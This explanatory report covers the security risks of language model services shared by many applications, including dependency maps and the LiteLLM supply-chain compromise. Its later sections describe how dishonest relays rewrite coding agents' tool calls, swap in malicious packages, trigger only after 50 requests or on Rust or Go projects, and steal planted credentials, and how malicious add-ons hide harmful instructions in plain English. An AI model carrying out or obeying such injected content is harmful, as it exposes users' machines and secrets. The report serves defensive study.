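# Security risks of language model services shared by many applications

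## How many applications come to depend on one language model service

A language model is a program, trained on very large collections of writing, that produces text in reply to text. Running the best models takes more money and hardware than most organisations have, so most buy access from a *provider* that runs them. A *customer*, which may be a hospital, a bank or a single programmer, holds an account with the provider and sends requests from an application over the internet. (Technical papers call the customer a tenant.) Thousands of unrelated applications can therefore depend on the same model, and often on the same software and computers around it. A *shared service* is any model, inference server, relay, library or cloud on which many separate applications depend.

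Security specialists have mostly examined applications one at a time. Sharing a model service raises further questions, such as how many applications a single fault would affect and who could notice it. To answer them, an assessor has to know what lies between an application and its model.

### The path of a request

A dental clinic, for example, might have a booking assistant on its website, written by a small software firm. When a patient asks to move Tuesday's appointment, the assistant combines the message with standing instructions and a list of free slots. It passes the result to a *library*, a package of ready-made code that puts the request into the format the language model provider's interface requires. The firm chose the library, but other people wrote it, and a great many other applications use the same code.

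The library may contact the provider directly, but often it contacts a *relay* (also called a router, gateway or proxy), a service that passes requests from applications to providers. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the relay checks who is calling, selects a provider account from a pool that its operator manages, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, returns the answer and records the usage for billing. The clinic's encrypted connection ends at the relay, which opens a second one to the provider, so the relay can read the whole exchange. The clinic cannot tell from outside whether it got the provider's exact answer or a substitute.

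Relays can also share the same software. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) describes relays as a common way for coding agents (programs that use a model to write and run code) to reach their models, and reports 1.25 million downloads of one ready-made relay package, New API. The number of relays in use must be smaller, since not every download becomes a running relay. But a flaw in the package would affect every relay running the flawed version.

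For *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues bought access to two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, through 20 relays and compared the results with those of the official services. In the first round, nine relays gave answers different enough from the official ones for the test to flag them. Four relays returned tool calls (instructions for the application to take some action) although the request had disabled tools. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text by which providers bill) than the official service did for the same request. In repeat tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 pairs of relay and model had gained or lost a flag, so the result of a single check can soon be out of date. The sample was not random, and a flag does not prove that a relay swapped the model, since altered settings or a stored answer could have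 the same effect. When several intermediaries handle one request, the customer may notice a problem but be unable to tell which of them caused it.

*AEX* (2026) lists further components at or near the provider: gateways, logging, and middleware that inserts default settings or policy text into the request. The request then reaches the *inference server*, the software that runs the model and schedules many customers' requests on the same hardware. It processes requests in batches, so the dental patient's question may well share a batch with a stranger's tax query. It also keeps a *KV cache*, a store of intermediate results that lets it skip work on text it has already processed. Another company may own the machines. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company serves its Claude models through its own interface, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, on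 three families of chips. The intermediaries that handled the request can also alter the reply on its way back.

The clinic and its software firm control only the application and the choice of their immediate suppliers. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), tries to make one party accountable for each component. The application developer is responsible for checking inputs and filtering outputs, and the framework provider for the security of its software. The organisation that serves the model is responsible for secure endpoints and isolated execution, and the platform provider for infrastructure and uptime. The model provider is responsible for the model and for disclosing its weaknesses. None of the framework's eight roles is specific to relay operators, though "platform provider" is probably the closest. CoSAI wrote the framework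 because, when an incident crosses these layers, the model provider tends to blame the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer, and the application team blames the limits of the model.

### What a test of one system leaves out

Before an organisation can test a system, it has to decide where the system ends. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *system boundary* as all the components that an official authorises for operation, excluding separately authorised systems to which they connect. Under this *single-system boundary*, the clinic's assistant falls inside and an outside relay or provider ordinarily falls outside. The boundary makes sense because a tester has no right to probe servers that belong to others, and an official can hardly vouch for machines that someone else runs.

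Specialists in language models now assess the security of whole deployments, but only one deployment at a time. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) defines a deployment by six things: the model, the process that builds its prompt and context, the data it can reach, its tools, the authority it holds, and the human oversight around it. Two deployments of the same model can therefore differ greatly in security. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) adds diagrams of how attacks and defences combine across one end-to-end system. Both improve on testing the model alone. But none of the six items covers how many other deployments use the same model, so a clinic would get the same score whether it was the provider's only customer or one of a million.

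A fault at Anthropic in August 2025 fell into this gap. From 5 August a routing error sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts, which degraded the answers. The error at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread traffic over its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

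A customer whose request went to a wrong server was likely to stay on it for follow-up requests, so some customers got a run of bad answers while others got none. If requests had instead been misrouted at random, an application owner who sent 100 test requests in the middle of August would have had a 0.992<sup>100</sup>, or about 45%, chance of all 100 going to the right servers. The owner's own code had not changed, and an ordinary security test of the application would have found nothing to repair.

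Anthropic had a view across all its customers and still took weeks to find the cause. Its evaluations did not capture the degradation, its privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, and two further bugs in late August made user reports harder to interpret. A view across all customers is therefore necessary for catching this kind of fault early, but not sufficient.

### Four ways in which sharing matters

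The routing error led to a *common-cause failure*, in which several systems fail because of one underlying fault. Such a fault can occur anywhere along the path. An expired certificate at a relay or a power cut at a data centre would have the same effect.

*Interference between customers* happens when one customer's requests change what another customer receives. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) produced such cases on two widely used inference servers, vLLM and SGLang, in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*. In one case, a request picked up stale KV cache entries from another request and returned a wrong answer. In another, a single customer's valid request starved unrelated customers of service. Each request was acceptable on its own, but their timing and overlap caused the failures, so a tester who sends requests one at a time will miss them.

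Sharing also helps attackers, because a wording that defeats a model's safeguards can work on many of the applications built on that model. Changing to another provider may not help much. According to Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, models with different names can acquire the same weaknesses through overlapping training data, near-identical designs and distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. They call the result a "vulnerability monoculture", after *monoculture*, a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same system or on systems built in similar ways.

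*Aggregate harm* is visible only when someone considers many requests, accounts or applications together, and it can occur without any fault. For example, a fraudster could open 300 accounts and use each to request one polite reminder about an unpaid invoice. Every application would work as its owner intended, and a safeguard that judges each request alone would have no basis for blocking any of them, because any bookkeeper might make the same request.

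### The arithmetic of independent and shared failure

If 1,000 applications each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. This number is the same whether or not the applications have anything in common, so it cannot be used to detect a common cause.

If the failures are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far a year typically strays from the average, is

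√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1.

About three out of four years have between 7 and 13 failures. The probability of 30 or more failures in a year is below one in a million.

Now let all 1,000 applications fail from one shared cause, again with a yearly chance of 1%. In 99 years out of 100 nothing happens, and in the remaining year everything fails. The average is still 10 a year, but the standard deviation is

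1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 99.

Real services fall somewhere between. If *n* applications each fail with probability *p*, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ (0 for independence, 1 for always failing together), the standard deviation is

√( *n* *p* (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) ρ] ).

A correlation of 0.01 is too small to detect by watching two applications, yet it raises the standard deviation from 3.1 to 10.4. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to 31.6. Small correlations matter because 1,000 applications form 499,500 pairs.

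The owner of a single application faces the same 1% chance of a bad year in all these cases. The difference matters to whoever has to deal with the applications together, such as an insurer or a regulator. The calculation treats failure as all or nothing and assumes the 1% is known. It fits common-cause failures, and attacks that succeed everywhere at once, much better than it fits interference, which may reach only the customers on one server at one moment. It doesn't apply to aggregate harm, where no application has failed.

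### From operating systems to language models

The worry about depending on one supplier's software is older than language models. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Pfleeger and five other security specialists argued that dependence on Microsoft's software had become a danger to society. They cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, had spread so fast because their makers could be nearly certain what the next computer would be running. The publisher, a trade association, had long pressed for action against Microsoft, but it described the analysis as the specialists' own. The word "monoculture" was already in use, and Geer thought, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, that the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest had probably introduced it in 1997.

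The argument relied on the difference between redundancy and diversity. A spare machine protects its owner against random breakdowns, but not against an attacker who can reach both machines and exploit a flaw they share. Geer and colleagues therefore proposed that no operating system should exceed 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or in government, and claimed that this would "moot monoculture risk".

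The arithmetic above does not support that. Split the 1,000 applications into two groups of 500, each with its own independent 1% risk of total failure. The standard deviation falls only from 99 to about 70, while the chance of at least one mass failure in a year roughly doubles, to 2%. Splitting the applications into *k* equal groups divides the standard deviation by √*k*, so it would take 100 groups to reduce it to about 10. Schneier, one of the seven, came to share a similar view, writing in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) that "two is little better than one". He added that computers are less alike than the potatoes of the Irish famine, the standard example of a monoculture. As evidence he cited the Storm worm, which infected between one and ten million machines out of more than a billion possible victims because firewalls, antivirus software and settings varied.

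That second objection applies only partly to language models. Each copy of Windows ran on a machine that its owner configured and patched, whereas customers of a hosted model call the same running service. Their applications still differ in instructions, tools and filters, and their requests may take different routes. The route made a large difference at Anthropic, where misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock but stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

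The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes widespread reliance on a few models as a source of single points of failure (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). These models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. Their uses are scattered over so many sectors that neither developers nor regulators can easily see everything a given model supports, a difficulty that Geer and colleagues did not face in this form. This hampers testing before release, and repairs afterwards disrupt the applications already running. The passage doesn't estimate how often to expect such failures, so it is better evidence that the dependence exists than of how much alarm it warrants.

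There is also a strong case for sharing, and part of it comes from the 2003 report. Geer and colleagues saw the greatest danger at the edges of the network, among people who were not security experts and did not want to be. They thought the core was much safer because trained specialists watched over it. A hosted model moves work from the edge to the core. The dental clinic could never build its own defences against malicious requests, but Microsoft, for example, builds safety systems into its hosted model service for every customer. A provider can also fix a fault once for everybody. Schneier argues more generally that one operating system run by experts is far more secure than two run by less skilled administrators.

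Suppose 1,000 applications each have an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, and that moving them all to a skilled provider cuts this chance to 0.2% but makes them fail together. Expected failures drop from 10 a year to 2, but the standard deviation rises from about 3 to about 45, and all 1,000 applications fail in one year out of 500 on average. Whether the move is worthwhile depends on how much worse a simultaneous failure is than the same number of separate ones. For example, a patient whose clinic cannot take bookings can normally ring another clinic, but this doesn't help if both clinics use the same service.

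## Mapping what applications have in common

Two clinics may use the same model service without knowing it. Each clinic knows the firm that built its booking assistant, and each firm knows its immediate suppliers, but usually nobody has a list of all the components behind the two assistants. A *dependency map* provides this by listing the components that each application in a defined set relies on.

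### Drawing up the map

The assessor first decides whose applications to cover, such as those of one hospital group or of all the banks under one regulator, and lists them. The list should include small tools that a single department bought, because they can rely on the same suppliers as the large ones.

For each application, the assessor then records the model and its exact version, any *adapter* (a small add-on file that changes a model's behaviour), the library, the relay, the inference server, the cloud and the network provider. Libraries are the easiest to find, because programmers list them in an installation file. The address the application sends its requests to usually identifies the relay. The assessor normally has to ask suppliers which clouds and networks they use.

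Published research is a poor guide to which of these fields matter. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations*, sorted the literature on language model supply chains by component. They counted 218 works on data, models, prompts and code, but only 11 on platforms such as clouds and model-hosting sites, and 8 on tools for building and deploying models. An assessor who relied on this literature would record the model carefully but might omit the relay.

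Next, the assessor marks every component that more than one application depends on. The assessor has to match names carefully, because the same model may appear under its developer's name in one row and under a cloud company's product name in another.

The last step is to rank the components. Call any set of components that can together serve a request a *route*. An application with a backup has at least two routes. If a component stops working, the application fails only if the component is on all its routes. If an attacker controls the component, the application is exposed even if only one route in use passes through it. This gives two counts for each component *c*:

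*F*(*c*) = the number of applications that have *c* on every route

*E*(*c*) = the number of applications that have *c* on at least one route

Adding a route to an application can lower *F* for the components already in use, but it can only raise *E*. A hospital that adds a second provider to guard against outages also sends its patients' messages to a second company. A backup provider doesn't help if an attacker inserts malicious code into a library that both routes use, as happened with LiteLLM, a widely used package for connecting to many providers.

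### Two providers with one point of failure

Suppose a hospital group has five applications. Relay R runs on cloud X. Provider A sells its model through clouds X and Y, while provider B hosts its model on its own machines. The last column shows the cloud that hosts the relay or, if there is no relay, the model.

| Application | Provider | Library | Relay | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | A or B | L | R | X |
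| Letters | A | L | none | X |
| Billing | B | M | R | X |
| Staff rota | B | L | R | X |
| Translation | A | M | none | Y |

Cloud X ranks first, with four applications that fail if it stops. Relay R and library L follow with three each. Providers A and B have only two each, because the booking assistant can switch from one to the other, but an attacker who controls either provider could reach three applications.

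Any one of L, R and X can stop the booking assistant, even though it looks like the best protected of the five. All three are on both of its routes, {A, L, R, X} and {B, L, R, X}.

To see how much this matters, suppose that each provider is down 0.5% of the time, that the relay and the cloud are each down 0.1% of the time, and that all of them fail independently. (The library is left out to keep the sum short.) Both providers are down together for 0.005² = 0.0025% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year. An owner who thought only about providers would expect this figure. The actual downtime is

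1 − (1 − 0.005²) × 0.999² ≈ 0.2%,

or nearly 18 hours a year. The second provider was still worth having, since with one provider the total would be about 61 hours. But a third provider could save at most another 13 minutes. A direct connection to provider B that avoids both the relay and cloud X would cut the total to about 18 minutes, provided that the assistant itself does not run on cloud X.

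### Public maps of models and applications

Researchers have drawn similar maps from public information. An early one, *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023), documented 64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications from 63 organisations, with 356 dependencies among them. It identified *hubs*, on which many other items directly depend. These included the Pile, a text collection that at least five organisations had used for training, and the interface to OpenAI's ChatGPT, on which companies in many industries were building products. The map included only datasets, models and applications, so two applications that shared only a relay or a cloud would have appeared unconnected.

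Bommasani and colleagues wanted the AI industry to handle shared faults as the American car industry does. Carmakers have procedures for recalling every car with brakes from a faulty batch, and when several makes of car develop the same fault, investigators can trace it to a common part. The researchers were not confident that either would happen with AI models. If someone showed that an attacker had tampered with LAION-5B, a collection of images used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, it was unclear how the firms building on Stable Diffusion would find out.

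Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) built a much larger map in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*. They collected 3,859 applications in 36 categories from Hugging Face, a website where people publish models, datasets and applications. Only 2,008 of the applications listed their models, which came to 2,975 in all. Many models on the site were made by *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. Ma and colleagues wrote a program that traced the models each one was made from and the models made from it, and ended up with 109,211 models.

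The applications had few models directly in common. Of the 2,975 models, 2,059 served only one application, and the most widely shared, FLUX.1-dev, served 64. The models' ancestry was far more concentrated. Twenty-six root models, which do not descend from any other, had family trees more than 1,000 models wide, and another 135 had trees more than 100 wide. Width here normally means the largest number of descendants at one level. These 161 families contained 98,436 models, or 90.1% of the total. Most chains of fine-tuning had at most two steps, although one had 40.

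The 90.1% figure describes published models and does not mean that 90% of applications depend on 161 roots. Once the program reached a popular root, it added every descendant it could find, whether or not any application used it, so large families were bound to make up most of the collection. The sample also differs from the commercial market. FLUX.1-dev generates images, and the runner-up, a version of CLIP that served 60 applications, matches images with text. The sample includes no business products that their makers publish elsewhere.

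Ma and colleagues also searched online discussions for user reports of 13 kinds of risk. They read 4,407 candidate reports and kept 393, of which 50 were about applications, 325 about models and 18 about datasets. Security, hallucination (confident but false output) and privacy made up 86% of the reports about models, and only three reports concerned adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to make a model go wrong. In one report about an application, someone who had just opened an account on the chat service HuggingChat found four conversations that belonged to other people.

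These are complaints, so their number depends on how many people use a component and how many of them bother to complain. The categories are also loose, because one example of "hallucination" is a model that sometimes returned an empty answer. The evidence on libraries is firmer because public databases list software flaws. Ma and colleagues matched the libraries to 1,229 known vulnerabilities and found that 49% of the applications depended on at least one affected library. But an application may never run the part of the library that contains the flaw.

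Common ancestry matters to an assessor only if related models are alike in ways that affect security. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), an analysis of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, provides some evidence that they are. Models in the same family resembled each other, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to be more alike than a parent and its child. It therefore makes sense to mark two applications as related when their models have a common parent, even if neither application uses the parent itself. But the traits analysed included licences, languages and documentation, and a shared licence is not evidence of a shared security flaw.

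### How concentrated the market is

Neither public map shows how many organisations buy from each commercial provider. Some of the best current figures come from finance. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 financial firms, AI vendors and regulators for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Of the 342 financial firms that answered the question about models, 76% used OpenAI's, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. For cloud services, 46% used Amazon, 29% Microsoft and 24% Google. The centre was certain that the mix of model providers had shifted in the months since the survey.

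These are usage rates, not market shares, because a firm could name several providers. The 342 firms mentioned the ten providers in the centre's main comparison 896 times, or 2.6 times per firm. OpenAI's 261 mentions came from 76% of the firms but make up 29% of all mentions, and neither percentage measures how much work the firms send it. In the terms of the map, 76% corresponds to *E*, the share of firms that a compromise might expose. *F*, the share that would fail without OpenAI, could be far smaller, or not much smaller if firms use different providers for different jobs and cannot swap them. A firm can also use a model without using its developer's service. For example, DeepSeek, named by 15% of the firms, publishes its models for anyone to download and run.

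British figures suggest that financial firms' cloud providers are more concentrated than their model providers. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that the three most common suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported, but only 44% of the model providers. In the 2026 edition, three suppliers accounted for 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Only about 100 firms completed the 2026 questionnaire, and the two categories may not match, so the rise from 73% to 79% may not reflect a real change. The 2024 gap between cloud and model providers is large enough to take more seriously, so a bank with two model providers should check whether it also has two cloud providers.

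The British government has also focused on cloud providers. It has designated four companies as critical third parties, whose resilience the financial regulators oversee. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) lists them as the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. None of them specialises in developing models.

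### Why maps are incomplete

Bommasani and colleagues use the term "dark matter" for items that must exist but about which the public knows essentially nothing. OpenAI, for example, disclosed no details of the data behind GPT-4, and companies often do not disclose which models their own products use. An application's owner may also not reveal which model it was built on. Of the 3,859 applications that Ma and colleagues collected, 1,851 listed no model. They could confirm that 64 applications used FLUX.1-dev, but from that count alone, the true number could be anywhere from 64 to 1,915. If the applications that listed no model used FLUX.1-dev at the same rate as the others, the total would be about 123, but nobody knows whether they did.

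Researchers are developing ways to infer a model's ancestry from the model itself, but these methods have limits for mapping what applications have in common. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that no intermediate model is missing from the collection, and a secret base model breaks that assumption. The language model tests in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) covered only models on Hugging Face. Inferring ancestry is harder for an assessor who can only send requests to a provider's model.

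Distillation, which trains a new model on another model's outputs, leaves even less trace. The two models share no files, and a record of fine-tuning links would show them as separate families, even though the new model may have inherited weaknesses from the other.

Resellers also hide dependencies. A software firm may buy model access from a reseller that buys it from a relay, but the firm's contract names only the reseller. So two firms with different resellers can depend on the same relay without either having a document that mentions it.

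Maps also go out of date. A provider can replace a model with a new version while its name in an application's settings stays the same, and a relay can change its supplier without telling anyone. Every entry therefore needs a date and, where the provider offers one, a fixed version number. An assessor who relies on yearly questionnaires will usually miss changes that last only two weeks.

Private contracts are the last large gap in the map. Bommasani and colleagues required a public source for every entry, so readers can check the map, but it excludes anything a company would disclose only in confidence. Customers often don't know much more than the public. Wraight reports that in the 2026 British survey, 24% of firms claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they got from third parties, compared with 77% for systems they had built, and 81% relied on assurances and contracts from the vendor.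 Regulators could demand the information and combine it across firms, but the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that few regulators collect data on such dependencies and nearly half have no plans to start within two years.

An assessor can record why information is missing. Bommasani and colleagues used different entries for a fact that must exist but is undisclosed, a fact that someone looked for and did not find, a field that nobody had filled in, and a field that did not apply. Without these distinctions, an empty relay column could mean that the application has no relay or that nobody asked. With them, the assessor can give a range for the number of applications that use each component, from those known to use it up to all those that might.

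### From counting dependencies to judging harm

Even a complete map would only count the applications that depend on each component. In the hospital example, cloud Y comes last because only the translation tool depends on it. If doctors in the emergency department use that tool to ask patients about allergies, an hour without it may do more harm than an hour without the other four applications together. If translation had a weight of 10 and each of the others a weight of 1, cloud Y would score 10 and cloud X would score 4. Provider A and library M would come first with 11 each, because each supports translation and one other application. The hospital would have to set these weights by judging the harm to patients, which the map doesn't show.

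Real counts can be distorted in the same way. Of the applications that Ma and colleagues collected, 2,498 had received no more than 50 "likes" from users, so a flaw in a model behind a hundred of them might affect hardly anyone. In British finance, firms rated only about 7% of their AI systems as highly material, meaning that a failure would seriously affect the firm. Wraight reports that third parties supplied 39% of all the systems but 53% of the highly material ones. Counting every system equally would therefore understate how much the firms depend on third parties for their highly material systems.

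The two rankings also require different information about each application. For failures, the assessor needs to know how long people can manage without the application and whether staff can do its work by hand. For exposure, the assessor needs to know what data passes through it and what actions it can take. A relay that carries only opening hours can have the same *E* as one that carries medical records, though an attacker would clearly prefer the medical records.

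## Checking the libraries, relays and add-ons that applications share

A dependency map shows which components deserve the closest checks. Inspecting them once is rarely enough, because other people write them and can change them at any time. LiteLLM, for example, is both a library and a relay that organisations can run themselves. Programmers and their build systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, according to PyPI's *Incident Report*. On 24 March 2026, the newest version on PyPI contained malware.

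### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a program that checks other software for known flaws. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, a group known as TeamPCP misused an automated account of the Trivy project to publish a malicious version on 19 March. The group also altered 75 of the 76 version labels on the Trivy component for GitHub's build service, so a project that asked for an older, harmless version by its label could get the malicious code.

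LiteLLM ran the scanner Trivy as a safety check when building its software. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) names three weaknesses that let attackers exploit this check: the build did not fix which version of Trivy it used, all its steps ran in one shared environment, and that environment held permanent credentials for publishing releases. Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, believe that the malicious scanner gave the attackers these credentials. The attackers then uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. They did not change the public source code, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

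PyPI and LiteLLM, which investigated the incident themselves, both trace it to stolen credentials. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, however, attributes it to dependency confusion, in which an installer downloads an attacker's package instead of a trusted one.

The malware searched each computer for SSH keys (which open connections to other machines), database passwords, credentials for the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, and environment variables (settings where programs often keep secrets). It encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that contained LiteLLM's name but did not belong to the company, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). In version 1.82.7, the malware ran only when a program loaded the relay part of the package. Version 1.82.8 added a file that runs whenever Python starts, according to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply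 Chain Attack* (2026), so the malware could steal credentials even on machines where no program used LiteLLM.

The attack was discovered because a bug made the malware launch processes endlessly. Callum McMahon of the company FutureSearch was testing an add-on for the code editor Cursor, and the add-on installed LiteLLM without his asking. His computer ran out of memory and froze. *Anatomy of a Supply Chain Attack* describes how he traced the problem to the new package, decoded the hidden code and published the first warning. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* argues that with better code the attackers would have escaped notice altogether. That is probably too strong, since researchers regularly scan PyPI for malware, but detection could easily have taken much longer.

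PyPI quarantined the package after receiving 13 user reports. LiteLLM replaced its credentials, brought in Google's security firm Mandiant, and paused all releases for a week. It then published v1.83.0 from a rebuilt pipeline, the automated steps that turn source code into a published release. The new pipeline had isolated environments and short-lived credentials.

LiteLLM told affected users to replace every credential on the infected machines. This was urgent for other projects too, because attackers use stolen credentials to compromise more packages, which then collect more credentials. The Trivy compromise had already led to the compromise of two PyPI packages, LiteLLM and telnyx.

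### How long the malicious versions were available

LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, reports that Daniel Hnyk found 46,996 downloads in a 46-minute window. PyPI, which imposed the quarantine, reports a window of 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads.

PyPI's timeline is hard to reconcile with the shorter ones. It puts the first user report at about 11:58, 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and the quarantine at about 13:11. A 40-minute window would have closed at 11:19, before anyone had reported the problem to PyPI. The download counts are also more consistent with the longer window. If all 119,000 downloads had happened within 46 minutes, the rate would have been about 2,600 a minute, compared with LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 for all versions together. Over 152 minutes, the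 rate is about 780 a minute, or 46% of normal, which fits PyPI's estimate that 40% to 50% of installations fetch the newest version.

Both counts could be right if Hnyk's covers only the first 46 minutes. That would leave about 72,000 downloads for the other 106 minutes, or 680 a minute, which is plausible. This doesn't explain the 40-minute figure, but an investigator doesn't need to settle that, because LiteLLM warned everyone who had installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00, and PyPI had deleted the files by then.

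Download counts are a poor measure of victims, since one build system may download the same package many times a day. Hnyk also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the malicious versions. About 2,060 packages could therefore have brought in the malware, as McMahon's add-on did, though not all of them necessarily did. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the malware might have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

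### What a dishonest relay can read and change

A customer's encrypted connection ends at the relay, so the relay holds prompts, answers and tool calls in plain text, along with any passwords in them. A dishonest operator can therefore read this data without breaking in. Even an honest operator can cause harm, for instance by merging customers' identities.

A dishonest relay could change the dental clinic's tool call so that it cancels an appointment instead of moving it. The altered call would still have a valid format, and the assistant would have no original to compare it with. A changed tool call can do more damage with a coding agent, which runs commands on a programmer's own machine. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two basic attacks: rewriting a tool call and silently copying secrets. It also describes two refinements of the first, in which the relay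 replaces the name of a software package with that of a malicious one, or behaves honestly until some condition holds.

To find out how common such relays are, Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid relays and collected 400 free ones from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes the procedure. For each relay, the researchers opened an account and ran a coding agent through it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits the damage harmful commands can do. They executed every returned tool call and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A second agent reviewed the suspicious cases. The researchers counted a relay as injecting malicious code only if it rewrote a tool call into a command or package that an attacker controlled. They also planted Amazon cloud credentials and a cryptocurrency key to see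 whether anyone would use them.

One paid relay and eight free ones injected malicious code. Seventeen free relays led to later use of the planted Amazon credentials, and one took the cryptocurrency. Two of the injecting relays hid what they did. One waited for 50 requests before injecting code, and the other injected it only when the agent was running commands without human approval on projects written in Rust or Go.

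These are minimum counts, because a relay may have copied secrets without using them or acted maliciously only under conditions that the tests never met. If a relay alters one tool call in 200 at random, a tester would need about 600 calls for a 95% chance of seeing at least one alteration. If it alters calls only in Rust projects, tests on Python projects won't reveal this, even with a million calls.

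The result for paid relays is too imprecise to show that paying makes customers safer. One case among 28 paid relays would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.1% to 18% if the sample had been random. It was not, and most of the relays came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. The study also left out relays that large companies run for themselves.

Resellers can buy from other relays, so one request may pass through several. If three relays were drawn independently from the free sample, the chance of including at least one injecting relay would be 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%.

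To see how honest relays get drawn into such chains, Liu and colleagues also set up poorly protected decoy relays. These soon carried other people's traffic, including 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex and 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval, so whoever controlled a decoy could have changed those commands without having to disguise the changes.

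### What coding agents do with altered answers

Liu and colleagues sent altered tool calls to four agent programs, and none of the programs checked whether the provider's answer had changed in transit. All the ordinary alterations and 99.6% of the package substitutions arrived in a valid format. A permission prompt or a sandbox may still stop the agent from running a validly formatted command.

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* examined how agents act when a relay inserts a malicious tool call into the model's answers. The researchers recorded the model's answers while agents worked on three real programming tasks, then replayed them through their own relay, which inserted one malicious call in each run. They tested 400 different calls on each task, for a total of 1,200 runs per combination of settings. Because the replayed answers were the same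 each time, any change in the agent's actions came from the insertion and not from the model's usual variation.

The relay inserted the malicious calls in four ways. It replaced the whole answer, appended the call to it, rewrote the explanation to match the call, or generated a new answer, word by word, that blended the call into the original. None of the four agents tested (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) blocked any of the calls.

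The researchers first ran the agents in modes that skip approval, but they got the same result with several stricter settings. Claude Code's planning mode, in which the agent is only supposed to read files, enforced this limit through instructions to the model, so it did not stop a call that the malicious relay inserted after the model had answered. Some agents also had automatic reviews of risky commands, but the review requests passed through the same relay. The researchers did not test modes in which a person approves each action.

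A programmer would probably not notice the attack from the finished work. With four different models behind Claude Code, the share of tasks completed successfully fell by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points when the relay replaced answers. Three tasks are too few to estimate well how often such attacks would succeed in practice, but they show that none of the four agents had a working defence at the relay.

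### Add-ons and automatic updates

An agent *add-on* is a package of instructions, code or both that gives an agent a new ability, such as searching a calendar. Public registries distribute add-ons much as PyPI distributes libraries, and they must handle submissions from similar numbers of unknown authors. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day.

Add-ons are harder to screen than libraries because an agent's model reads their descriptions and instructions. An attacker can write a harmful add-on in ordinary English, with no malicious code for a scanner to find. Attackers already use add-on registries. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, cites a Koi Research report on 341 malicious add-ons, called "skills" in the report's title. This count doesn't measure what share of add-ons are malicious or how many people installed them.

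Other add-ons connect the agent to a server that someone else runs, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. The server receives the agent's requests in plain text and can return forged results. Its owner can also change how it behaves without publishing a new version of the add-on, so a customer's earlier checks may no longer apply.

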